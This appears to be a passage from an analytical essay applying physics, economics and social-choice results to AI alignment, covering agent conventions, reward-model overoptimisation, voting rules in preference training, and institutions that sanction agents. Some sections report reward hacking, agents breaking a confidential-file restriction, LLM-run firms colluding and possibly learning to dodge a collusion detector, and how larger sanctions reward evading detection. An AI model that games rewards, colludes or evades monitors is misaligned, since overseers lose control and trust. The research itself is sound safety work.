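Physicists also study crowds with models like the magnet, with opinions in place of spins. In the naming game, two players drawn at random from a group each choose a word. They gain if the words match and lose if they don't. In the standard computer version, a player who makes a match forgets every other word. The group eventually settles on one word without anyone coordinating it. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024), Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli replaced these players with language models and reported that the models also formed shared conventions.

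A committed minority is a group of players who stick to a new word whatever the others do. According to the theory of critical mass, such a minority can overturn an established convention once it reaches a certain size. That size would matter to a safety engineer because it would determine how many compromised agents a group can tolerate. Experiments with people suggest about 25%, but observations outside the laboratory range from 0.3% for some changes in language to 40% for gender conventions in corporate leadership. Almost any threshold found in a group of AI agents would therefore be consistent with the theory, so the engineer has to measure it for the models and task in question.

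Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, object that the models in the experiment may have converged because they had already learned the naming game's expected outcome from their training data. The game is well known, and the prompt states its rules. In their *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), the experimenters answer that a model may recognise a game without using what it has learned about it. They point to other games in which language models behave differently both from people and from players who know the solution. They also found that groups developed a collective bias towards particular words, and that the strength and direction of this bias varied between models, which a memorised solution would not easily explain.

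The reply makes pure recall unlikely, but recall could still be part of the explanation. A test could separate the two explanations by keeping the familiar wording but rewarding players for choosing *different* words. If the group converged anyway, it would be relying on recall instead of responding to the reward.

### Following the majority

The closest match between AI and the magnet comes from a simpler experiment. In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024) gave each agent in a group one of two meaningless opinions, labelled k and z. At each step they picked an agent at random, showed it a list of all the other agents and their opinions, and asked which opinion it wanted to support. They randomly swapped the labels to cancel any preference a model had for one letter.

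Let $m$ be the share of agents with the first opinion minus the share with the second. For nearly every model they tested, the probability that an agent chose the first opinion was close to

$$P(m) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\tanh(\beta m) + 1\right]$$

This is the rule for a spin in the magnet model, with $\beta$ now measuring how strongly an agent follows the majority. The curve is a fit, and it fitted GPT-3.5 Turbo badly. The curve implies that the average choice is $2P(m) - 1 = \tanh(\beta m)$, so the group settles where $m = \tanh(\beta m)$, and a lasting majority needs $\beta > 1$.

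Full agreement takes more. When everyone else agrees, an agent still dissents with probability $1 - P(1) = 1/(1 + e^{2\beta})$, or roughly $e^{-2\beta}$. In a group of $N$ agents this makes about $Ne^{-2\beta}$ dissenters at any time, which falls below one when

$$\beta > \tfrac{1}{2}\ln N$$

The threshold rises from about 2.0 for 50 agents to about 3.5 for 1,000. De Marzo and colleagues found that $\beta$ usually falls as the group grows, so each model has a critical group size beyond which full agreement becomes practically impossible. They estimated this size at about 30 for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, $\beta$ was still well above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest group they tried.

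De Marzo and colleagues then timed how long whole groups took to agree. GPT-4 Turbo's groups took only slightly longer as they grew, as the magnet model predicts for a high $\beta$. The times for Llama 3 70B and GPT-4o rose sharply near their critical sizes. The analogy is well founded here because the researchers measured how single agents respond to a majority, and the group's behaviour follows from that response by mathematics that applies to both spins and agents. Even if the models had learned to follow majorities from their training data, that would matter little as long as they respond the same way in use. But a different task could change how the agents respond, and therefore how the group behaves. When the researchers called the opinions "yes" and "no", the models preferred "yes" so strongly that the curve no longer fitted.

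The comparison with primates is weaker. Primate species with a relatively larger neocortex live in larger groups, and De Marzo and colleagues found that critical group size also rose with a model's score on a test of knowledge and reasoning. They placed humans on the same curve, at a group size of about 200. But the human figure is an estimate of how many relationships a person can maintain, whereas an agent in the experiment only has to read a list.

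The group may be limited by how well the models read the list of opinions. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) re-examined the experiment and found that models recognised a strong majority, such as three agents in four, at every group size, but got worse at noticing a slight majority as the list grew. De Marzo and colleagues had reported that the same models did not get much worse at simple counting in longer lists, so the question isn't settled. The answer matters to anyone who hopes to prevent collusion by keeping groups of agents above their critical size, because if the limit lies in reading the list, the agents could remove it by using a tool that counts the opinions.

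## Which results from economics carry over to training AI on human preferences?

The magnet's equation describes groups of agents only because researchers measured how single agents respond to a majority. Empirical regularities, which are patterns economists have observed in, say, banks or firms, also need a fresh measurement before anyone applies them to AI, because they may not hold in a language model. A theorem follows from its assumptions by logic alone, so it holds for AI wherever those assumptions do, and researchers only have to check the assumptions.

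Economists have studied two problems that also arise in reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers can't ask a person about every answer a model produces, so they train a second network, the reward model, to predict which of two answers people would prefer. The reward model gives each answer a score, and developers then train the language model to produce answers with high scores. The first problem is that the score is only a stand-in for what people want. The second is that people often want different things.

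### Goodhart's law

In 1975 Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, wrote in a paper on British monetary policy that a statistical pattern usually stops holding when policymakers try to use it for control. Suppose the money supply and inflation have risen and fallen together for years. If a central bank holds down the money supply to control inflation, banks and their customers may move to kinds of credit that the official figure leaves out, and the old relation breaks down. The better-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", came later. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation* (2025) traces it through Keith Hoskin to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who popularised it in 1997.

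In 2018, David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four variants of Goodhart's law, which *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises. The examples here apply them to a reward model.

| Variant | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The measure contains noise | The top-scoring answer is partly a lucky one |
| Extremal | The measure and the goal part company at extreme values | Longer answers are better up to a point, but the highest scores go to rambling ones |
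| Causal | The measure and the goal go together, but raising one does not raise the other | Informative answers tend to be long, but padding informs nobody |
| Adversarial | Somebody games the measure | A capable model looks for answers that fool the reward model |

With four variants to choose from, we can find a label for almost any disappointing result, and the label alone predicts nothing. The regressional variant does have exact mathematics. Suppose an answer's score is its true quality plus independent noise, both follow bell curves around zero, and their variances are $V_q$ and $V_z$. The expected quality of an answer that scores $s$ is then

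$$\frac{V_q}{V_q + V_z}\,s$$

If quality and noise have equal variances, an answer that scores 4 has an expected quality of 2. The score is higher than the expected quality, but a higher score still means a better answer on average. If this kind of noise were the only problem, developers could raise the score as high as they liked without making the answers worse.

### From a saying to a curve

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found that the answers do get worse. Collecting the necessary human judgments would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, in place of people. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on most of these labels. They then selected answers by the proxy's score and scored the selected answers with the gold model.

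The simplest way to select is best-of-$n$, which means drawing $n$ answers from the language model and keeping the one the proxy scores highest. To measure how far this moves the model from its original behaviour, Gao and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL} = \sum_x P(x)\ln\frac{P(x)}{P_0(x)} \qquad\qquad \mathrm{KL}_{\text{best-of-}n} = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

Here $P_0(x)$ is the probability that the original model gives answer $x$, and $P(x)$ is its probability after selection. The divergence is zero if selection changes nothing. Let $d$ be its square root. The gold score, measured from the original model's average, followed

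$$R = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy. The slope of this curve is $\alpha - 2\beta d$, so the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, with a value of $\alpha^2/4\beta$. At twice that distance it is back to zero. With the invented values $\alpha = 0.8$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the curve looks like this.

| Distance $d$ | Answers drawn, $n$ | Gain in gold score |
|---:|---:|---:|
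| 1 | 6 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 147 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 22,000 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 24 million | 0.0 |

A developer who watched only the proxy would see its score improve all the way down the table.

Gao and colleagues chose the formula by trying several on their data, which is accommodation. But they had seen results only up to $n = 1{,}000$ when they chose it, and it still fit when they extended the experiment to $n = 60{,}000$. They also found that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ change smoothly with the size of the proxy, so one can forecast the peak for a proxy of another size. Goodhart's remark suggested what to look for, but the evidence for the formula comes from these experiments and doesn't depend on central banking.

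Reinforcement learning gave a different curve, $R = d(\alpha - \beta\ln d)$, which cannot be right near $d = 0$, where its slope is infinite. Reinforcement learning also moved the model much further for the same improvement, so a safe distance for one method is a poor guide to a safe distance for the other. Many developers subtract from the reward a penalty proportional to the KL divergence, hoping to keep the model where the proxy is reliable. In these experiments the penalty worked no better than stopping training early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings.

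"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" attributes the fall in the gold score mainly to the extremal variant of Goodhart's law. The adversarial variant was not expected to appear because the paper's models were too weak to manipulate a reward model on purpose, and the paper advises caution in extending the curves to models that could. The curves also leave out the gap between what human labellers choose and what they want, because the gold score comes from a model, whereas people sometimes choose an answer that only appears to be what they want.

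*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested methods that train on people's comparisons without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's verdicts as the gold standard, and the curve for reinforcement learning fitted them well. A quadratic in $d$, the form of the best-of-$n$ formula, fitted about as well. As with power laws and their alternatives, the data support the rise and fall but do not show how steep the fall is at larger $d$.

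### Rare, enormous errors

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that whether a KL penalty can work at all depends on how often the reward model makes very large errors. The errors are heavy-tailed if extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential curve. In that case, a model can get an arbitrarily high average reward while staying arbitrarily close to the original model and being no more useful.

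Suppose the chance of an error larger than $t$ is $1/t^3$. Errors above a million would then occur once in $10^{18}$ answers. If training makes them occur once in 100,000 answers, the average reward rises by about 15, since such errors average 1.5 million. The divergence is only about

$$10^{-5}\,\ln\frac{10^{-5}}{10^{-18}} \approx 0.0003 \text{ nats}$$

and the other 99,999 answers are as they were. A penalty on divergence hardly touches this strategy.

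Kwa and colleagues prove the opposite when the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality. Weakening the penalty then makes true quality rise without limit, provided that quality has no upper limit. They therefore examined two openly published reward models, whose scores looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for text that would earn an extreme score. A model that used the highest-scoring text they found in 1% of its answers would gain only about 0.02 in average reward, while adding 13 nats of KL divergence.

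This seems to conflict with the fall that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues think the likely explanation is that real errors depend on the quality of the answer. For example, a reward model could score very good and very bad answers perfectly but make large errors in both directions on middling ones. It would be unbiased at every level of quality, yet the highest scores would go almost entirely to middling answers. The theorem is sound, but one of its assumptions probably fails for reward models in use, and a developer would be mistaken to rely on the reassuring half of it.

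El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, likewise prove that the outcome depends on the tail of the gap between measure and goal. Pushing the measure further is useless in what they call the weak form of the law and harmful in the strong form. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) also describes a benign case, where the goal has a heavier tail than the gap and optimisation stays useful. The law is therefore not universal, and developers have to find out which case they are in.

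### How much data a given push needs

A proxy trained on more comparisons should withstand more optimisation, but Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how much more. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one. If the true quality of answers follows a bell curve, the gain over the original model can grow no faster than

$$\sqrt{\min(\ln M,\; K)}$$

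where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the permitted KL divergence. The reasoning is that training on preferences resembles picking the best of many random draws. The best of $n$ draws from a bell curve lies roughly $\sqrt{2\ln n}$ standard deviations above the average, and we cannot pick well among answers that nobody has compared. Since $d = \sqrt{K}$, this also explains why the gold score at first rises in proportion to $d$.

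They tested the part about data with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, using between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. Curves based on $\sqrt{\ln M}$ fitted the peak gains closely, with $R^2$ between 0.95 and 0.99. For the smallest proxy, plain $\ln M$ fitted about equally well, so the case for the square root depends partly on the theory. Both fitted far better than curves in which the gain grows with $M$ itself or with its square root.

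If the gain is proportional to $\sqrt{\ln M}$, 500 times as much data, the whole range of the experiment, raises it by only 40%. The permitted divergence should grow with $\ln M$, so ten times as many comparisons allow only about 2.3 more nats. The theory puts an upper limit on the gain but does not describe the decline past that point. Nobody has yet tested the rule on human preferences. Aouad and colleagues list this test as future work.

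Engineers can also favour high-scoring answers without always taking the top one. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) analyses this softer version of best-of-$n$.

### Arrow's theorem

The discussion so far has assumed a single true quality that the reward model can fail to measure. There may be no such quality when people disagree. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision, has dealt with this problem since 1951, when the economist Kenneth Arrow proved its most famous theorem.

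Suppose several people each rank three or more options, and we want a rule that combines their rankings into one. Arrow required the rule to produce a complete, consistent ranking for every possible set of individual rankings. If everyone prefers A to B, the combined ranking must put A above B. The order of A and B must also depend only on how people rank those two, a condition called independence of irrelevant alternatives. Arrow proved that only a dictatorship, in which one person's preferences always prevail, meets all these conditions.

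Majority voting can fail to produce a consistent ranking. If three people rank the options A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B, then majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, give the usual conclusion that a rule without dictators or vetoes has to relax independence of irrelevant alternatives. Many rules do this, and they often pick different winners.

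### The voting rule inside a reward model

Developers who train a reward model on many people's comparisons are using such a rule, whether or not they chose it. The standard method, the Bradley–Terry model, assumes that a person prefers answer $a$ to answer $b$ with probability

$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_a - r_b)}}$$

and finds the scores $r$ that make the recorded comparisons most probable. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that when people disagree, these scores rank the answers by Borda count. Under that rule, named after an eighteenth-century Frenchman, an option earns one point from each voter for every option that voter ranks below it.

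Suppose 55 people rank three answers A, B, C and 45 people rank them B, C, A. A majority prefers A to each of the others. The Borda counts are

$$A = 55\times 2 = 110 \qquad B = 55\times 1 + 45\times 2 = 145 \qquad C = 45\times 1 = 45$$

so B wins. If we fit the Bradley–Terry model to the same preferences, with every pair compared equally often, the scores come out at 0 for A, 0.53 for B and −0.99 for C.

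| Comparison | People who prefer the first | Share the fitted model predicts |
|---|---:|---:|
| A over B | 55% | 37% |
| A over C | 55% | 73% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

The model predicts the wrong share for every pair, but its total for each answer is right. A's two predicted shares add up to 1.10, as do its two actual shares, and the predicted totals for B and C also match their actual totals. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) prove in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that the best fit always matches the totals in this way, an identity they trace to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo. An answer with a higher score has a higher predicted total, so ranking the answers by score gives the same order as ranking them by total wins, which is the Borda order.

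Whether B is the wrong choice depends on what C is. If C is a different answer, B looks like a decent compromise, because nobody ranks it last and 45 people rank A last. Halpern and colleagues note that Borda favours broadly acceptable answers over divisive ones, and that critics find the results bland. But C could equally be a slightly worse paraphrase of B, since everyone who prefers one of them to A also prefers the other. In that case B wins only because the options include a near-copy of it, and without C, A would win 55 to 45. Language models often produce near-copies, which is why Conitzer and colleagues want rules under which adding one doesn't change the result.

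People can also gain by misreporting their preferences under Borda. If the 55 people who like A pretend to rank B last, the counts become 110 for A, 100 for C and 90 for B, and A wins. Every reasonable voting rule sometimes gives people a reason to misreport, but some procedures resist it in particular cases. Conitzer and colleagues give the example of three people who rate an answer 3, 6 and 6. The first person can lower the average from 5 to 4 by reporting 0, but cannot change the median of 6.

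The theorem about Borda has assumptions too: unlimited data, pairs drawn evenly from all the answers, and a reward model that can give each answer any score. Developers often depart from it in another way, by first reducing the judgments on each pair to a majority verdict. According to Halpern and colleagues, the fitted scores then follow Copeland's rule instead, which counts how many other options each option beats by majority. Under that rule A would win, because it beats two others.

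### What comparisons leave out

A comparison records which answer a person prefers but not how much. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises school students on applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so training teaches the chatbot to leave it out. Suppose 80 users each lose 1 unit of value when the chatbot mentions the grant and 20 users each gain 50. Mentioning it is worth 920 units in total, but the comparisons run 80 to 20 against it, just as they would if the 20 gained only 1 unit each. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover average value from comparisons alone, however many it has.

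A training method can detect disagreement between labellers. In one experiment, reward models learned to give each answer a range of scores instead of a single one, using data in which some labellers had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful answers, a standard reward model scored the harmful answer higher 25% of the time. The rate was 13% for a model that ranked answers by the bottom of their range, and its accuracy at recognising helpful answers was only slightly lower, at 66% instead of 68%. The theorem explained why a single score would hide the conflict between labellers, but it took the experiment to show that using a range of scores works.

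### Designing the vote

Conitzer and colleagues conclude that developers should choose the voting rule openly, though they offer proposals rather than results. In one proposal, the members of a jury each rank the same answers, a stated rule combines the rankings, and the reward model learns from the combined ranking. In another, a model learns to predict how each kind of person would rate an answer, and developers combine the predictions for a representative sample of the population. They also suggest that where people disagree deeply, it may be better to build several AI systems than to force one on everybody.

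Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, tested the standard method against two basic requirements. First, if everyone prefers one answer to another, the reward model should score it higher. Second, if some achievable ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, the method should produce it. When the reward is linear, meaning a weighted sum of an answer's features, the standard method can violate both requirements. Every similar method that minimises a convex loss, the kind easiest to optimise, can also violate both.

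The first failure is surprising because Borda count always respects unanimity. It arises because a linear reward model has to use one set of weights for every answer, whereas a voting rule can place each candidate separately. The weights that best fit the large, contested differences can put two similar answers in an order that everyone rejects. Textbook results about Borda count assume that any ranking is possible, so a designer who relied on them would have been wrong about the reward model.

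Ge and colleagues designed a rule that meets both requirements. It ranks the answers from first place down. For each place, it considers the answers that some set of weights could put there without overruling a unanimous preference, and picks the one with the best Copeland record. They stress that their results are theoretical and that they were not trying to outperform existing methods. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) has since reported a practical algorithm that violates the two requirements less often than the standard linear model, on both artificial and real data.

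### Does training fall under Arrow's theorem?

Some researchers have applied Arrow's theorem directly to training on human feedback, but the theorem doesn't prove that aligning an AI system with a whole society is impossible. It covers rules that combine people's rankings into a single ranking. Developers can collect ratings instead, though they must then decide whether one person's 7 means the same as another's. A language model also doesn't have to produce a ranking, because it can give different answers on different occasions or to different people. Arrow also required the rule to work for every possible set of rankings, whereas on many questions people mostly agree.

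Elections also differ from AI training in having a fixed list of candidates that every voter can see. A language model can produce a practically unlimited number of answers, and people compare only a tiny sample. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) cites an objection by Jessica Dai and Eve Fleisig that the answers also form a structured space and that the model changes as developers collect data. Halpern and colleagues add that the trained model's behavior is what matters in the end, and that a reward model with desirable voting properties may still produce a model that behaves badly. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) addresses part of the problem by working with distances between answers, which most earlier research left out.

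I think the objection refutes the sweeping conclusion but not the useful part of the argument. A developer who does combine rankings into one ranking, for an unrestricted range of opinions, has to give up one of Arrow's conditions. The Borda result shows that the standard method gives up independence, and the example with 100 people shows the harm this can do.

### Contracts with gaps

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, borrow from the economics and law of contracts. A complete contract would state what a worker receives for every action in every possible situation. Nobody can write one, because people can't foresee everything, drafting is expensive, and courts can't verify some of what matters. For example, a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday doesn't cover what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield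 argue that reward functions, the rules that assign rewards to an AI system's actions, have gaps for much the same reasons. For example, OpenAI rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, and it learned to circle and collect points without finishing the race.

One theorem from this literature carries over rather well. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that when a worker has two tasks and only one is easy to measure, it can be better to pay less for the measurable one. Paying teachers by test scores, for example, may lead them to neglect creative problem-solving. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that a self-driving car may likewise need a weaker reward for speed, because courtesy to other drivers is hard to reward.

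To see why, suppose that speed $s$ and courtesy $c$ are equally valuable, so total value is $s + c$, and that the car can achieve any combination with $s^2 + c^2 = 1$. Designers can reward courtesy only weakly, at 0.2 per unit. If they reward speed at 1 per unit, the car earns the most reward with $s = 0.98$ and $c = 0.20$, for a total value of 1.18. If they cut the reward for speed to 0.2, it earns the most with 0.71 of each, and total value rises to 1.41. This version requires a trade-off between the two goals but not wages or a dislike of effort, so it applies to software as well as to a driver.

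Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's main recommendation is to build AI systems that can predict how a community would judge an action and count likely disapproval against it. Suppose a robot learns to carry boxes across an empty room, and one day a vase stands in its path. If its reward mentions only boxes, it will knock the vase over. A human worker whose contract mentions only boxes would walk around it, because law and custom supply what the contract leaves out and the worker can predict what other people would condemn. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield don't want designers to write in particular norms, which they consider as hopeless as writing a complete contract. Even a norm against breaking vases would need exceptions, since most people would sacrifice the vase if the boxes held urgently needed medical equipment.

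They acknowledge that a worker has their own interests and needs an incentive to serve the employer, whereas designers choose an AI system's goals. But they argue that once the stated reward differs from what people want, the system and its designers are in conflict anyway. They also concede another main difference, that fines and lost reputation are hard to transfer to a machine. Whether designers can build sanctions that work on AI agents is a separate question.

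The central conjecture of "Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment" (2018) is that any robust solution to alignment will need norms from outside the reward function. It is hard to say what evidence would count against this. If a robot without such norms breaks a vase in its path while carrying boxes, the result fits the conjecture. If it avoids the vase, a supporter can reply that it picked up the norms somewhere, or that it would fail elsewhere and so is not robust. Today's language models would very probably steer the robot around the vase, because they have learned from an enormous amount of human writing what people think of breakages. That also fits the conjecture, but the paper did not predict that models would acquire norms this way.

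A narrower claim in the same paper is easier to test. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield hold that a community's norms cannot be reduced to individual preferences, and that learning to predict norms is a different task from learning preferences. Researchers could train one model on what individuals prefer and another on what communities condemn, then test both on unfamiliar situations fixed in advance. If the model trained on preferences predicted the community's verdicts equally well, designers would have little reason to build the separate mechanisms that the contract analogy recommends.

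## Do institutions designed for people make groups of AI agents safer?

Organisations have always had to work with members who make mistakes and sometimes cheat. A company might have one employee order a payment, another approve it, and an auditor check the accounts. It doesn't need all three to be honest, as long as they don't conspire. Several researchers want to run groups of AI agents in the same way, so that a group can be safe even if some of its agents are not.

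Waites (2026), in *Artificial Organisations*, takes the theory behind this from James March and Herbert Simon, who argued in 1958 that nobody has enough attention, memory or computing ability to handle a complex problem alone. Organisations compensate by dividing the problem into manageable parts. Simon later illustrated the benefit with two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, whose watches each have 1,000 parts. Tempus adds the parts in a single sequence, and the unfinished watch falls apart whenever a customer interrupts. Hora builds stable units of ten parts, joins these in tens, and then joins the ten larger pieces, so an interruption spoils only the unit in hand. If each step has a 1% chance of interruption, the average number of steps needed to join $n$ pieces is

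$$\frac{0.99^{-n} - 1}{0.01}$$

Tempus needs about 2.3 million steps to finish a watch. Hora needs about 1,170, which is 111 units at 10.6 steps each. Hora is no more careful than Tempus but finishes a watch about 2,000 times as fast. (Simon's rougher estimate was 4,000.) The calculation does not depend on what Hora wants, so it also applies to an AI agent that sometimes loses its place.

Political economists study a different problem. People who share a goal may still prefer to let others do the work. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) recounts how Elinor Ostrom showed that communities sustain cooperation through rules about who may take part, who watches for cheating, what penalties follow and how members settle disputes. These rules work through people's motives. A villager who overuses a shared pasture may lose money and the neighbours' respect, which most villagers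 want to keep. Anyone who borrows such rules for AI agents has to find out whether any comparable loss changes what the agents do.

### What a sanction has to outweigh

*Institutional AI* borrows from mechanism design, the branch of economics that works out which rules will lead self-interested people to a desired result. If an agent gains $u$ from an action, an institution can change that gain to

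$$u' = u - S$$

where $S$ is the sanction for the action. If $S$ is larger than the most that any agent could gain by breaking the rules, no agent can profit by breaking them. This follows from the equation, but only if the institution catches every violation and each agent breaks the rules alone.

Suppose an agent can gain 8 units from a forbidden action and has a 20% chance of detection. A sanction of 10 would be ample if detection were certain, but here it costs the agent only 2 units on average and leaves it 6 better off. To deter the agent, the institution needs

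$$0.2\,S > 8 \qquad\text{so}\qquad S > 40$$

The institution may be unable to impose a penalty that large. If agents put down a deposit of 25 and have nothing else to lose, it has to raise the chance of detection above 32% instead.

Larger sanctions also give agents more reason to avoid detection. With a sanction of 50 and a 20% chance of detection, the forbidden action leaves the agent 2 units worse off on average. If the agent can halve the chance of detection, the action leaves it 3 units better off on average. Doubling the sanction to 100 would restore the deterrent, but it would also double the agent's benefit from each further reduction in the chance of detection.

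The framework is mainly about collusion, but it assumes that agents break rules alone. This is a serious limitation because colluding agents break them together, and each may gain more than it could by itself.

*Institutional AI* also claims that checking an institution scales better than checking agents. Testers would have to examine 4,950 pairs to check 100 agents for dangerous combinations, whereas they could check the institution once, however many agents joined later. But part of that check is confirming that the sanctions exceed the gains from breaking the rules, and those gains depend on the agents. A more capable new agent may find a violation with larger gains or a better way to hide one, and testers would then have to check the institution again.

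### A written rule and two automatic guards

Abdullah X compared institutions experimentally in the POLIS project, using the case of the confidential file that may leave an organisation only after approval. The project compared six arrangements in 2,304 of its 5,280 runs, with 384 runs for each. Sending the file to the outside specialist was always worth 10 points, while the in-house route was worth between 2 and 10. With no institution, the instructions did not mention the restriction. In those runs, the agent never broke it when the two routes were worth the same, but broke it 21% of the time when the in-house route was worth only 2 points.

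| Arrangement | Runs with a violation | Runs completed without one |
|---|---:|---:|
| No institution | 46 (12.0%) | 86.5% |
| Short written rule | 27 (7.0%) | 90.9% |
| Detailed written rule | 0 | 95.1% |
| Detailed rule plus the file's original permission | 7 (1.8%) | 93.5% |
| Automatic guard that checks current permissions | 22 (5.7%) | 93.2% |
| Automatic guard that checks original permissions | 0 | 95.6% |

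The guards are programs that check each action and block it if it breaks the rule. One guard relied on a record of permissions that could become wrong while the agent worked, which caused all 22 of its failures. The other checked the file's original permission and any genuine approval since.

No violations occurred with either the detailed rule or the guard that checked original permissions. The agent never attempted a forbidden transfer under the detailed rule. With the guard, it attempted forbidden transfers in 51 runs, and the guard blocked them all. The agent then finished the job properly in 44 of those runs.

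The two arrangements would probably perform differently if conditions changed. A less obedient model might ignore the written rule, but the guard would still stop it. A violation that the guard's designers had not foreseen might get past the guard, though a model that understood the rule's purpose might not commit it. An engineer who saw only the two zeros would not know which of these dangers to prepare for.

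Whether written rules or automatic guards appear to work better depends on which rows of the table we compare. Abdullah X warns against drawing either conclusion because the arrangements also differed in the information they gave the agent. For example, the detailed rule explained the restriction more fully than the guards' instructions did. The results also varied a great deal between models, and one of the four accounted for 18 of the 22 failures.

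A more basic limit is that one planning model made all the routing decisions. When it handed the file to a capable specialist, the software just marked the task as done. The main experiment therefore shows how institutions affect a single agent in a workflow with several roles, but gives little evidence about agents that respond to one another.

A smaller part of POLIS did involve groups. Four agents shared 100 units of computing power, and each requested an amount. In one comparison, every request was capped at 30, but only some agents knew the cap. Among agents that needed less than 30 and were told to maximise everyone's welfare, knowing the cap raised the number of requests for exactly 30 from 2 to 16 out of 256. Adding an instruction to request only what the task needed reduced that number to zero.

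In the same part of POLIS, when there was no cap, groups of GPT-4.1 Mini agents used the resource with 99.7% efficiency if each agent served its own owner, but only 82.5% if each tried to serve everyone. Some of the agents had apparently requested enough to cover the whole group's needs. Abdullah X noticed this after the main analysis and treats it as a hypothesis for a later experiment. If it holds up, designers cannot assume that agents that try to serve everyone will be efficient as a group.

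### Two firms in a market

In a companion paper that shares the title *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested sanctions on competing agents in a Cournot market, where firms decide how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. The market had two firms, each run by a language model, and both could make the same two goods.

The figures from the study they set out to replicate show why such firms might collude. Each firm can make one good for 40 a unit and the other for 50, and its rival's costs are the reverse. If the firms make $Q$ units of a good between them, its price is $100 - Q/2$.

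| | Firms compete | Each firm makes only its cheaper good |
|---|---:|---:|
| Output of each good | 73.3 | 60 |
| Price of each good | 63.3 | 70 |
| Profit per firm per round | 1,444 | 1,800 |

Each firm gains about 356 a round when the firms divide the market, while buyers get fewer goods at higher prices. The agents could not talk to each other, but they could see what each had produced in earlier rounds.

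Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared three arrangements, running each 90 times. The first had no rules, and the second put a written ban on collusion in each agent's instructions. In the third, a program checked for signs of a divided market and imposed warnings, then fines, then suspension, and firms that changed course could work their way back to good standing. The fines rose from 35% to 75% and then 100% of a round's profit. On a profit of 1,800, a single 35% fine is 630, which would deter a firm from dividing the market for one round if the chance of detection were above 56%. A fine of the whole profit would deter it if that chance were above about 20%.

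Enforcement greatly reduced collusion. On a scale from 0 to 4, average collusion was 3.1 with no rules, 3.0 with the written ban and 1.8 with enforcement. Severe collusion occurred in 50% of runs with no rules, 44% with the ban and 6% with enforcement. All six pairings of models colluded less under enforcement. The researchers fixed the institution's settings before collecting these runs, so they did not tune it to the reported results.

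The institution did not eliminate collusion, however, and 81 of its 90 runs still led to a warning or a heavier penalty. The program looked for firms that specialised in one good and for goods that one firm dominated, and the researchers calculated the collusion score from the same two signs. Agents could therefore lower their score by learning to avoid the pattern that triggers a fine, whether or not buyers benefited. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, which is a case of Goodhart's law. Total profit fell by 16%, but the fines account for part of that fall.

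When the program penalizes one of the two firms by suspending it, the other has a monopoly until the suspension ends. This happened only 12 times, but it shows how a sanction that works in a large market can defeat its own purpose in a small one.

The written ban failed, but the detailed rule in POLIS worked. The tasks may explain the difference. POLIS forbade a particular transfer, which an agent can recognise when deciding whether to make it. Collusion is a pattern across two firms and many rounds, so an agent that keeps making what it makes most cheaply may never face a choice to which the ban clearly applies. The models also differed between the two experiments. Whatever the explanation, a result about written rules in one setting is weak evidence about another.

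### Separate roles for writing and checking

Waites applied organisation theory to writing documents. An agent called the Composer writes a draft, the Corroborator checks its claims against the sources, and the Critic judges whether the text on its own would convince a reader. The Critic cannot see the sources, so it cannot excuse a gap in the argument by relying on evidence that the draft leaves out. If either the Corroborator or the Critic rejects the draft, it goes back to the Composer.

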